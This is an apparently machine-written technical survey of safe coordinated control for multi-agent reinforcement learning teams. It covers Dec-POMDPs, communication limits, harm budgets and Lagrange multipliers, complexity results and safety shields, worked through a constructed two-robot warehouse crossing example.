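# Safe Coordinated Control of Multi-Agent Teams under Partial Observability and Limited Communication

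## How a team task with safety limits is stated

Safe coordinated control of multi-agent teams is the study of how robots or software agents that share a goal can work together without doing damage. It draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that increase a numerical reward, and on control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. Researchers usually study warehouse robots, drone swarms and automated vehicles, and have also begun to study teams of language-model agents. The problem is hard because each agent sees only part of the world and can send the others few messages or none.

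The central question is how to train or restrict the team members so that their combined actions do no harm, and how much this reduces the team's output. The answer depends heavily on how one states the task, because "safe" has several mathematical meanings and a team can satisfy one while failing another.

### The model

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, had in mind cases such as two robots that push a box together, where every message takes time that the robots could have spent pushing. A similar pair will serve here: two delivery robots, A and B, whose routes through a warehouse share one crossing. The model has the following parts, in the version that Amato (2024) sets out in *An Introduction to Centralized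 Training for Decentralized Execution*:

- A set of agents, here A and B.
- A set of states, with a probability for each possible starting state. A state records everything relevant at one moment: where both robots are, how fast they move, what they carry.
- A set of actions for each agent, say "fast" and "slow". The combination of all agents' actions at one time step is the joint action.
- A transition function, which gives the probability that a joint action $a$ taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
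- A reward function $R(s,a)$, one number for the whole team. Here it is 1 for each parcel delivered.
- A set of observations for each agent. A's sensor covers its own aisle and the crossing, but shelves hide the aisle that B comes from.
- An observation function, which gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action. A dusty sensor that misses B one time in twenty enters the model here.
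- A horizon (the number of time steps in an episode) and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Most work needs only one of the two.

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. It usually uses the whole history of observations, because earlier ones can still be informative. For example, if A saw B turn into the far aisle ten seconds ago, A has reason to expect B at the crossing soon. Amato notes that a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent. In the plain model, the team wants the joint policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward over an episode.

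The transition function takes the joint action as its input, and each robot controls only its own half of that action, so A cannot make the crossing safe on its own. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that could each cross an unprotected junction safely alone, but both decide to cross, each unaware of the other.

Some made-up numbers show how far this can go. They are a constructed example and come from no experiment. Suppose that each robot settles on one speed for a whole shift, with these results:

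| Speeds | Deliveries per shift | Expected collisions per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 10 | 0.2 |
| Both slow | 7 | 0 |
| One fast, one slow | 6 | 0.3 |

Whether robot A's speed is safe depends on robot B's speed. Driving slowly is safe for A only if B also drives slowly. If B drives fast, A raises the expected number of collisions by slowing down, because B then reaches the crossing while A is still on it.

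Blame for a safety violation is hard to assign to individual agents. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, describe three robots carrying a large payload towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep going. If training penalizes all three equally for a crash, it steers them towards conflicting corrections and the group deadlocks. For the same reason, Zheng and colleagues make the safety cost depend on the joint action. Gu and colleagues had made each agent's cost depend on the state and that agent's own action, so other agents affect that cost only through later states. This suits a car that runs a red light and causes trouble seconds later, but it fits less well when two simultaneous actions together cause the damage.

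### Training together, acting apart

Most learning methods in this field use a scheme called centralised training, decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm has access to every agent's data. During execution, each agent acts on its local observations and any messages the task permits. Amato says that nobody has formally defined the scheme, and takes it to cover any method that trains with information the agents will lack during execution.

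In a common version, the algorithm trains a critic, a neural network that takes the full state as input and estimates how well the team will do from there. The algorithm uses these estimates to update each robot's own policy. After training, the robots run without the critic. Alternatively, a central controller could choose all the actions at run time, but it would need fast and reliable links to every robot, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Each robot could also learn alone, but then A's environment keeps changing because B is learning too.

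Central training cannot let A see around the shelves, but it can give the pair a convention, such as "both drive slowly". They need coordination to settle on this convention, but can then follow it without exchanging messages. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give an extreme example with two "blind" robots on a small grid. Neither robot sees anything, and neither has a move that is safe regardless of what the other does, yet a sequence of moves fixed in advance takes both to their targets without a collision.

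In the standard Dec-POMDP, agents cannot explicitly share information (*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, 2026), so many researchers add a communication channel. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) adds a set of messages to the model and, for every ordered pair of agents, a link status that is 1 if a message arrives intact and 0 if it does not. Real channels have four common limitations, all of which matter at the crossing.

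Limited range means that A hears from B only within some radius, which may be shorter than A's braking distance, although other robots can sometimes relay a message. Bandwidth limits how much a message can hold, perhaps to a single bit for "I am entering". Training around such a limit goes back at least to *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), whose agents exchange unrestricted real-valued messages during training but only a few discrete signals afterwards. Delay makes messages out of date. If B moves at two metres per second and its message is half a second old, A's information about B's position can be a metre off. Message loss is probably the most dangerous of the four limits, because A can no longer take silence to mean that nobody is coming.

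Researchers have studied these limits unevenly. Much of the work on limited bandwidth assumes that messages arrive instantly and intact. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) lists seven methods tested under limited communication range. Only one of the seven was also tested under limited bandwidth, and only one under message loss.

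### Three ways to write "safe"

Nothing in the Dec-POMDP mentions damage. The simplest way to bring it in is a penalty in the reward: subtract a fixed amount $p$ for every collision and let the team maximise what remains. In the crossing example the scores become

- both fast: $10 - 0.2p$
- both slow: $7$
- one of each: $6 - 0.3p$

Slow driving scores higher than fast driving when $7 > 10 - 0.2p$, that is, when the penalty $p$ is above 15. At a penalty of 10, fast driving scores 8, so the team keeps driving fast and colliding. At a penalty of 20, fast driving scores 6, so slow driving is better.

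The figure of 15 is three lost deliveries divided by 0.2 avoided collisions, so it depends on the warehouse. If fast driving yielded 12 deliveries, the threshold would be 25, and a penalty of 20, which was high enough before, would produce an unsafe team. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in practice, where small penalties produced policies that broke the safety limits and large ones produced policies that did the task badly.

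A second problem arises only in teams. Suppose the penalty is 20 and two robots already drive fast, for a score of 6. If A alone slows down, the score drops to 0. A learning procedure that changes one robot at a time will treat every step towards safety as a mistake, and in this example no penalty, however large, changes that.

The second way keeps damage out of the reward. Each time step produces a harm cost $c(s,a)$, a number that records damage, and the designer sets a harm budget $d$, an upper limit on the expected total over an episode:

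$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this formulation among the most popular, partly because total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so the same learning tools apply. If each collision costs 1, a budget of 0.2 permits fast driving and a budget of 0.1 rules it out.

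Algorithms commonly enforce a budget with a Lagrange multiplier, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) interprets as a price on harm. The multiplier works like the penalty $p$, except that the algorithm raises it when the team exceeds the budget and lowers it when the team stays under. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the multiplier starts at zero, and each adjustment is ten times the amount by which the team is over or under budget. The robots drive fast and exceed the budget by 0.1, so the multiplier rises by 1 per round. Once it passes 15, they switch to driving slowly and stay 0.1 under budget, so it begins to fall. It then hovers around 15 because neither plan uses the budget exactly, though a plan that randomises between them could.

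A limit on the average still allows some very bad episodes. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes it from a stricter budget that every episode must respect. The third way of stating safety, the zero-violation constraint, is stricter still and forbids the team from ever entering an unsafe state. Zhang and colleagues write it as $h_i(o_i) \le 0$ for every agent $i$ at every time step, where $h_i$ is a function of agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ that is positive when the agent is unsafe, for instance too close to another robot. Under this constraint, the two delivery robots' only option is to drive slowly and give up three deliveries in ten.

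In theory, a harm budget of zero is equivalent, since a total of non-negative costs can average zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. This strictness is attractive for robots, where even one collision may be unacceptable. But it ignores the degree of risk, so it rules out a plan that averages 9.9 deliveries per shift with one collision in a million shifts as firmly as it rules out reckless driving.

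### What experimenters measure

Researchers usually report the return together with a measure of harm. The harm cost is the total damage in an episode, with each event weighted by its severity. Violations per episode are the number of times the team breaks a limit, regardless of severity. Zhang and colleagues define the safety rate as the share of agents that stay safe for a whole episode. These measures can rank the same two teams differently.

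Suppose one pair of robots collides once in each of 20 shifts out of 100, and another pair collides ten times in each of 2 shifts out of 100. Both pairs average 0.2 collisions per shift, so both meet a harm budget of 0.2, but the first has a safety rate of 80% and the second 98%. Someone who repairs the robots may have no preference between the pairs, but someone who has to stop the warehouse after any collision would prefer the second.

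Limiting an average can also limit a probability. Suppose each unsafe time step has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost per episode must stay below some small number $\delta$. An episode with any unsafe step has a total cost of at least 1, so the probability of such an episode is at most $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost of this kind and shows that the guarantee weakens somewhat when a discount factor makes later steps count for less. A low probability of an unsafe episode does not guarantee a low average, however. If a robot gets stuck in an unsafe spot for 50 steps in one episode out of 100 and stays safe in the rest, the probability of an unsafe episode is only 1%, but the average is 0.5 unsafe steps per episode.

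Zheng and colleagues penalize each episode according to its worst safety violation. If a payload comes ten centimetres too close to a wall, the penalty is the same whether this happens once or throughout the episode.

The safety rate describes single agents, though readers tend to take it as describing the team. Zhang and colleagues report rates of about 98 to 99% for teams of three in simulation. At 98%, if failures are independent, the chance that all three agents stay safe is $0.98^3$, or about 94%. Collisions between teammates are not independent failures, since each involves at least two agents. If agents always failed in pairs, the chance would be 97%. The gap between the single-agent and team rates grows with team size. With 100 agents at 99% each and independent failures, all of them stay safe in only about 37% of episodes.

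A team that never causes harm may still fail at its task. Yang and Yoshida tested shields, filters that let an agent take only actions known to be safe, on two robots that otherwise moved at random on a four-by-four grid. With a cautious shield, the robots never collided, but both reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. With a less restrictive shield, they also never collided, and both reached their targets in about 93% of runs. Some experimenters therefore report a single figure that combines safety and task success. In the drone trials by Zhang and colleagues, a run was a success only if the drones covered all the goals and every drone stayed safe throughout.

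### Harm inside and outside the team

All the collisions discussed so far were between robots. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), like much of the robotics literature, surveys only the physical safety of the agents themselves. It groups safety requirements by the information needed to check them. The distance between teammates depends on the joint state of the team, whereas the distance to an obstacle depends only on the robot near it. This scheme can treat a person in the aisle as a moving obstacle, but it does not cover a blocked fire door.

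A side effect is damage that the task reward does not account for, often to people or things outside the team. Test environments such as AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife were built partly to measure side effects. A team can do well on every measure above and still cause many of them. Suppose the robots drive slowly and occupy the crossing for so long that warehouse staff start climbing over a conveyor belt to get past. The robots still have no collisions, no harm cost and a safety rate of 100%, because the designer's harm cost counts only what happens between robots. Outsiders are also harder to plan around than teammates. A pedestrian sends no messages and did not take part in the training, so a convention such as "both drive slowly" does not help the robots predict what the pedestrian will do.

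## What mathematical theory proves about safe teams

With an exact model of the warehouse, a computer could in principle work out the best joint policy before the robots move. Theorists have studied how much computation this takes, how far communication reduces it, and whether a penalty on harm can keep a team within its budget. Most of their results assume a known model, which is a favourable case. A team that has to learn from experience faces the same difficulties and some new ones.

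### The cost of finding the best joint policy

Bernstein and colleagues proved that, with two or more agents, deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected return of at least $K$ over a given horizon is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a NEXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Planning for a single agent that sees the whole state takes polynomial time. For a single agent with partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. For a team, no polynomial-time algorithm can exist, and exact algorithms most likely need doubly exponential time.

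Suppose each robot receives one of two observations at every step and then chooses between two speeds. Over ten steps, a robot can encounter 2,046 observation histories, and its policy must pick a speed for each one. One robot therefore has $2^{2046}$ possible policies, a number with more than 600 digits.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of square tile can fill a square grid without breaking rules about which types may be neighbours. The grid's side length is written in binary, so a few dozen digits can describe an enormous grid. In the team task, the environment picks two grid positions at random and shows each of two agents only one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its position. The tiles must match if the positions are the same and obey the neighbour rules if the positions are adjacent. An agent shown a certain corner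 must also name a particular tile. The team receives 0 if its answers pass every check and −1 otherwise. The agents can be certain of 0 only if both follow the same valid tiling, so a method that solved every team task would also solve every tiling puzzle, and the puzzle is known to be NEXP-complete.

The −1 penalty in this construction could equally represent a collision, so deciding whether a team has any joint policy that satisfies a zero-violation constraint is also NEXP-hard, even if task performance doesn't matter.

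The theorem assumes a horizon shorter than the number of states and concerns exact answers in the worst case, so particular warehouses may be much easier. But Bernstein and colleagues showed that with three or more agents, the problem stays NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Their proof adds a third agent that sees everything but can neither influence anything nor tell the others.

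*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows that free communication reduces the complexity of planning for a team from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. If all agents broadcast all their observations at every step, the team amounts to one agent with many sensors. If the pooled observations also reveal the state, planning takes only polynomial time. Pynadath and Tambe assume that every message arrives instantly and correctly, that agents never forget anything, and that all agents know this about each other. The argument fails if range or bandwidth is limited, or if messages are delayed or lost.

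Communication does not reduce the worst-case complexity of planning if sending messages carries a penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein formulated a model in which agents choose messages from a fixed alphabet and incur a penalty for each one they send. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* proves that this model is equivalent to the plain Dec-POMDP, so it is NEXP-complete as well. The model includes cases where the penalty is so high that the team sends no messages, which leaves it with an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

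All these results assume a fixed horizon. Without one, the problem can become undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved this in 1990 for separate programs that run forever, receive different inputs and must jointly satisfy a specification such as "every request eventually gets an answer". In the mid-2000s, Stavros Tripakis and John Thistle proved related results for supervisors, which are controllers that each observe some events in a finite-state system and can block some of them.

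The tiling puzzle helps explain why. If there is no limit on how long the environment can take to pick the two positions, the grid has no largest size, and the agents need an infinite tiling. No algorithm can decide in general whether one exists. This argument assumes that the agents can remember arbitrarily long histories. If their memory is capped, there are only finitely many controllers to consider, and algorithms that compute shields can still succeed by searching a restricted set.

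### Planning on what everyone knows

The common-information approach, which Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis set out in 2013, turns the team problem into a problem for one decision-maker. It divides information into two kinds. Common information is whatever all agents know, such as past broadcasts or the time on a shared clock. Private information is the rest, such as what agent A's sensor has picked up since A's last broadcast.

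*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) describes the method using an imaginary coordinator who has only the common information. The coordinator has no access to A's sensor, so it cannot respond to that sensor showing B by ordering A to slow down. But it can give A a rule, such as "drive fast if your sensor shows a clear crossing, and slowly otherwise". A rule like this, which maps an agent's private information to an action, is called a prescription. At each step the coordinator chooses one prescription per agent, and each agent applies its own. The choice depends only on common information, so every robot can compute the full set of prescriptions and get the same result as its teammates, without anyone acting as the coordinator.

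The coordinator faces an ordinary single-agent problem with partial observations. The hidden state consists of the state of the warehouse and every robot's private history. Standard methods therefore apply, including dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best prescriptions for every possible common history.

This does not avoid the hardness results, because the number of prescriptions can be huge. In the earlier example of robots with two observations and two speeds, if the robots share nothing, each has 1,024 possible private histories at the tenth step, and so $2^{1024}$ possible prescriptions. If they share everything one step late, only the latest observation is private, which leaves four prescriptions per robot: always fast, always slow, fast only if clear, and fast only if blocked. The coordinator then has 16 combinations to compare at each step,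 so even slightly delayed sharing can greatly reduce computation.

### A budget may require a shared coin

A team with a harm budget may need to randomise between plans. It can mix a productive plan that exceeds the budget with a cautious plan that stays under it, so that the average harm is within the budget. Without a budget, the team has no reason to randomise, because the return of a mix is the average of its plans' returns, and at least one of those plans must do as well as the mix.

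At the crossing, deliveries and expected collisions per shift were 10 and 0.2 with both robots fast, 7 and 0 with both slow, and 6 and 0.3 with one of each. Let the budget be 0.1 collisions. The only fixed plan within it is for both to drive slowly. Now suppose the robots agree in advance on a coin that both can see, and drive fast on heads and slowly on tails. They average

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 7 = 8.5 \text{ deliveries}, \qquad \tfrac12 \cdot 0.2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 0.1 \text{ collisions}.$$

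No mix can do better. Every plan makes at most 7 deliveries plus 15 times its expected collisions. The same bound holds for any mix, so 0.1 expected collisions allow at most $7 + 15 \times 0.1 = 8.5$ deliveries.

Separate coins work much less well. If A drives fast with probability $p$ and B independently with probability $q$, then

$$\text{deliveries} = 7 - (p+q) + 5pq, \qquad \text{collisions} = 0.3(p+q) - 0.4pq.$$

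If $s = p+q$, the product $pq$ is at most $s^2/4$, so the team has at least $0.3s - 0.1s^2$ collisions. Keeping collisions at or below 0.1 requires $s \le 0.382$. Deliveries are at most $7 - s + 1.25s^2$, which is below 7 for every such $s$ except zero. Always driving slowly is therefore the best the robots can do within the collision limit. If each robot chose its speed by flipping its own fair coin, the team would make 7.25 deliveries but have 0.2 collisions, because the robots would end up at different speeds half the time.

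The shared coin needs no messages during the shift, only a random seed loaded into both robots beforehand. Using it results in 0.2 expected collisions on fast shifts, so it works for a limit on the average but not for a zero-violation constraint.

### Strong duality and where it fails

The coin matters for a theorem that researchers would like to use to justify training with a Lagrange multiplier. For a joint policy $\pi$, a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and a budget $d$, the Lagrangian is

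$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c\Big] - d\Big).$$

Strong duality holds if

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The left side is the original constrained problem. If a policy exceeds the budget, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its score arbitrarily low, and if it stays within the budget, its lowest score is its return. On the right side, the team maximises return minus harm weighted by $\lambda$, and the designer looks for the $\lambda$ that makes this maximum as small as possible. If the two sides are equal, this search gives the same optimal value as the original problem.

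*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) states this equality for teams with an infinite horizon and discounted totals. It assumes finitely many actions, countably many possible observations, bounded harm and a reward that is bounded above. If some policy also keeps harm below the limit by a fixed margin (Slater's condition), the paper concludes that a finite optimal Lagrange multiplier exists. It specifies that agents randomise independently, with no common source of randomness.

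The crossing example contradicts the theorem in that form. It satisfies all the assumptions if the shift is a single decision after which nothing more happens. With multiplier $\lambda$, fast driving scores $10 - 0.1\lambda$, slow driving scores $7 + 0.1\lambda$, and mismatched speeds score $6 - 0.2\lambda$. The highest of these scores reaches its minimum, 8.5, at $\lambda = 15$. Choosing speeds with separate coins cannot change that figure, because it only averages the scores. But separate coins can achieve at most 7 within the budget, so the two sides differ by 1.5 deliveries.

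The proof wrongly treats the set of independent random policies as convex. Convexity would require the set to contain the average of any two of its policies. Averaging "both fast" and "both slow" gives a policy that picks each half the time, but agents that randomize independently can't produce it, because if each sometimes chooses fast and sometimes slow, their choices will sometimes differ. If the agents may share a random seed, the set becomes convex and the rest of the argument holds. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) includes shared seeds in its definition of a policy.

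With that repair, Khan and Subramanian's bound on the multiplier is useful. It equals the most reward the cautious policy could be losing, divided by that policy's margin under the budget. In the warehouse, slow driving loses at most 3 deliveries and has a margin of 0.1 collisions, so the multiplier is at most 30. Its true value is 15. At a budget of 0.01, the bound rises to 300. At a budget of zero, no policy has any margin, and the theorem no longer guarantees a finite multiplier.

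Khan and Subramanian build a learning scheme on this result, using centralised training and decentralised execution. Neural networks compress the agents' long histories into short summaries, and the agents learn policies from those summaries while the algorithm adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. The updates run on three time scales, and the multiplier changes more slowly than the policies so that they have nearly settled before it changes much. The criteria for a good summary do not depend on the multiplier, so the networks need not learn new summaries when it changes.

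Even the correct Lagrange multiplier does not determine the right policy. At a multiplier of 15, fast driving, slow driving and every shared mix of the two score the same, yet some of these mixes exceed the budget. Khan and Subramanian acknowledge the difficulty and expect it to matter less during learning, since the multiplier keeps adjusting to violations. That may be true of the average over training, but the policy in place when training stops could still have both agents driving fast.

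### Conditions that make planning tractable

A Lagrange multiplier turns the constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones, but each of those is still a Dec-POMDP and therefore NEXP-complete in general. Liu and Zhang showed that these problems are easier to solve when agents share enough information and their joint observations are informative enough. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) extends this work to teams that start with some fixed sharing of information and can share more but incur a penalty for doing so.

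Their central condition concerns the information structure, meaning who knows what and when. The structure is quasi-classical if, whenever A's action influences what B later observes, B by then knows everything that A knew when it acted. Otherwise A has a reason to pass hints through its behaviour, and B has to work out what A's movements reveal about what A saw. Liu and colleagues prove that planning without a quasi-classical structure can be PSPACE-hard even when their other conditions hold. Those conditions are:

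- Different beliefs about the state lead to measurably different joint observations. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$, the distance between the two distributions of observations is at least $\gamma$ times the distance between the beliefs.
- Agents decide what to share on the basis of common information alone. They may share private observations, but those observations may not influence the decision to share. If they do, the problem can be NP-hard.
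- Agents do not share or reuse actions that have no effect on the state. Without this condition the problem can again be NP-hard.
- The other agents' observations still distinguish between beliefs when any one agent's observations are left out. Without this condition the problem can be PSPACE-hard.
- The team can solve each single step of the planning problem in polynomial time.

Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues give algorithms that find a nearly optimal joint policy in quasi-polynomial time for eight information-sharing patterns. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. In one pattern, all agents share their observations and actions one step late. In another, a single agent controls how the state changes and shares everything immediately, while the others share after a fixed delay.

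For several of the patterns, Liu and colleagues meet the condition on single steps by assuming that the team's reward is a sum of terms, each depending on the state and one agent's action. This is a problem for safety because collisions at the crossing do not split up in this way. If they did, the figures for "both fast" and "both slow" would add up to the same total as the two mismatched cases, but the totals are 0.2 and 0.6. One pattern, in which A shares its observations immediately and B shares one step late, needs no special form of reward, though it still needs every report to arrive.

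Liu and colleagues also ran small experiments, with 20 random seeds per setting, in which agents shared information one step late by default. In Dec-Tiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and must agree on which door to open. Over ten steps, the team scored 3.31 with no extra sharing, 3.69 when extra messages carried a small penalty (included in the score), and 3.87 with full sharing and no penalty. On a three-by-three grid, the corresponding scores were 0.73, 1.03 and 0.15. Extra information without a penalty cannot lower an optimal team's score, so the 0.15 must come from the approximations or the learning. None of these experiments included a harm budget.

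*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) takes up a different case, in which links come and go with probabilities that depend on where the agents are and what they do. An aircraft might regain contact by leaving a jammed area. This model is also NEXP-complete, so it offers no general shortcut. Its authors instead built an exact search algorithm and compared the best achievable values with no links, intermittent links and permanent links:

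| Task (steps) | No links | Intermittent links | Permanent links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger (10) | 15.2 in 271 s | 34.7 in under 1 s | 60.5 in under 1 s |
| Firefighting (5) | −7.07 in 29 s | −7.07 in 49 s | −6.98 in 37 s |
| Mars rovers, links at survey sites (6) | 18.6 in 4 s | 18.6 in 143 s | 20.1 in 3 s |
| Medical evacuation at sea (7) | 3.27 in 2 s | 6.36 in 33 s | 6.62 in 1 s |

Intermittent links recovered about 96% of the value of permanent links in the evacuation task but added no value in the firefighting task. Intermittent links made the search much faster in some cases and much slower in others. At eight steps, the evacuation task with intermittent links exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory. Exact planning therefore remains limited to small problems, even where partial communication helps a lot.

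### What the theorems leave open for neural policies

Neural networks let teams tackle far larger tasks, but approximation errors quickly weaken the guarantees. Liu and colleagues bound the loss of their planner by $2\bar H\epsilon_r + \bar H^2\epsilon_z$, where $\bar H$ is twice the number of steps, $\epsilon_r$ is the error in predicted rewards and $\epsilon_z$ is the error in predicting what agents will share next. For an episode of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon_z$ of 0.001 alone allows a loss of 40 out of a possible 100, though the real loss may be far smaller.

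Strong duality has a similar limitation. The repaired argument covers all policies that depend on observation histories and every shared mix of them. A network of fixed size can represent only some of these policies, and agents usually draw their random actions separately, as in the case where duality fails. A possible remedy is to save several versions of the joint policy during training and use a shared seed to choose one at the start of each episode. At the crossing, an even mix of a "both fast" version and a "both slow" version would restore the 8.5 deliveries. Experiments are needed to determine whether versions saved from a large network would balance as well.

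Guarantees about learning itself tend to fall short of the best joint policy. Xiong and Singh (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints*, study training in which agents can only occasionally exchange data. Their analysis assumes that agents observe the state. Their algorithm aims for a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing its own behaviour. To come within $\epsilon$ of this target, it needs a number of communication rounds proportional to $\epsilon^{-3/4}$, so a tenfold smaller error takes less than six times as many rounds. At the crossing with a penalty of 20 per collision, "both fast" is such a policy, although "both slow" scores higher.

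The duality theorem also applies only to a team's final policy. It doesn't limit the damage done while the team is learning, which is one reason to train in a simulator. Estimating the harm a finished policy does is much easier than finding the best policy, because the designer can run the finished one many times and count the harmful events. If the robots complete 30,000 simulated shifts without a collision, the designer can be about 95% confident that collisions would occur in fewer than one shift in 10,000, provided the real warehouse behaves like the simulator.

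## Shields computed before training

A shield blocks dangerous actions before the agents take them, so it can protect any policy, whereas counting collisions in simulation tests only one finished policy. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model of what can happen, and the agents then train and work with it in place. This makes their random actions at the start of training as safe as their actions after training, which a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier cannot do.

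### Working backwards from bad states

The computation uses a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction. It has finitely many states and leaves out rewards. For each joint action it lists the states that could follow, but not how likely they are. The designer marks some states as bad, for instance those with two robots in the same cell. A centralised shield then gives, for every state, the set of joint actions that the team may take. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, compute it like this:

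1. Put all bad states into a set called Unsafe.
2. In every state, forbid each joint action that could lead to an Unsafe state.
3. If a state has no permitted action left, add it to Unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Unsafe stops growing.

The result is a fixpoint, so another round would change nothing. The procedure always ends because it can add only finitely many states. If a starting state turns out to be Unsafe, no shield exists. Otherwise, the shield forbids only the actions it has to.

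A made-up example with one robot shows why several rounds matter. The robot drives towards a wall at up to three cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. With two free cells ahead and a speed of 3, it can brake to 2 and reach the wall without crashing. But it can then slow only to 1, so it crashes on the next step. A filter that looked only one step ahead would allow the first move, even though a crash must follow. The first round puts "no free cells, speed 2" into Unsafe, and the second round adds "two free cells, speed 3". The state "three free cells, speed 3" stays safe because the robot can slow to 2, then 1, then 0.

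A shield can act before the agent chooses, by limiting it to safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Melcer and colleagues use replacement. When the shield replaces an action, their agents learn half the time from the action they took and half the time from the blocked action with a penalty of 10, so they gradually stop proposing unsafe actions.

Size is the main practical limit, because the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) reports 71,130 states in the raw shield for just two robots on a grid, and 170,348 for two particles with momentum. For continuous motion, engineers often use control barrier functions instead.

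### Dividing one shield among several agents

A centralised shield permits combinations of actions, but each robot controls only its own action. Suppose the two delivery robots are on either side of their crossing and each can enter or wait. Three of the four joint actions are safe, and only "both enter" causes a collision. A central controller could use all three safe joint actions, but two robots that choose independently cannot, because if each is permitted both to enter and to wait, they may both enter.

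Individual permissions are therefore safe only if every combination of permitted actions is safe. At the crossing, the two most permissive safe options are to let A enter or wait while B must wait, or to let B enter or wait while A must wait. Either option rules out a safe joint action, in which the robot without the right of way enters while the other waits.

The 2022 method starts from one safe joint action in each state and then tries to add each agent's other actions one by one, keeping an action only if all the new combinations are safe. On the grid, the two robots have five moves each, or 25 joint actions. The centralised shield permitted 23.30 of these on average and the divided shield 22.07. Computing the centralised shield took about five minutes on a laptop, and dividing it took under 30 seconds. The average loss is small partly because robots that are far apart cannot collide in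 one step, so in most states neither robot has to give way, but the loss is larger near a contested cell.

This method also assumes that all agents have the same safety-relevant information. The delivery robots don't, since shelves hide each robot's aisle from the other.

### When agents see different things

The 2024 paper drops that assumption. Its simplest algorithm, which Melcer and colleagues call naive, works as follows:

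1. Compute the centralised shield.
2. For each state, pick one set of individual permissions that is safe and that no extra action could enlarge.
3. For each observation an agent might receive, find all the states that could produce it. Permit only the actions that the agent may take in every one of those states.
4. If some observation leaves an agent with no permitted action, report failure.

The third step accounts for partial observability. If A's sensor shows a clear crossing, B could be ten metres away or just behind the shelf, so A's permitted actions have to be safe in both cases.

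Melcer and colleagues give a two-state example in which the naive algorithm can fail. Agents A and B each have two actions, say turning left and turning right. In state 1 they must turn the same way, and in state 2 they must turn opposite ways. A can tell the states apart but B cannot. Suppose the algorithm happens to fix A's action as left in both states in step 2. B must then turn left in state 1 and right in state 2. B gets the same observation in both states, so step 3 leaves it with no action.

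A safe protocol exists in which B always turns left, and A turns left in state 1 and right in state 2. A has to adapt because it has better information. The naive algorithm misses this protocol because it picks permissions for each state independently. Trying every combination is infeasible, because 100 states with two options each already have more than $10^{30}$ combinations.

Melcer and colleagues instead turn the choice into a satisfiability problem, or SAT: given a logical formula over true-or-false variables, find values that make it true. SAT is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers handle very large instances. One group of variables records which set of permissions applies in each state. Another records which actions each agent may take after each observation. The formula imposes three conditions:

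- Each state uses exactly one of its candidate sets of permissions.
- If a state's chosen set withholds an action from an agent, the agent may not take that action after any observation that the state could produce.
- After every observation, each agent has at least one permitted action.

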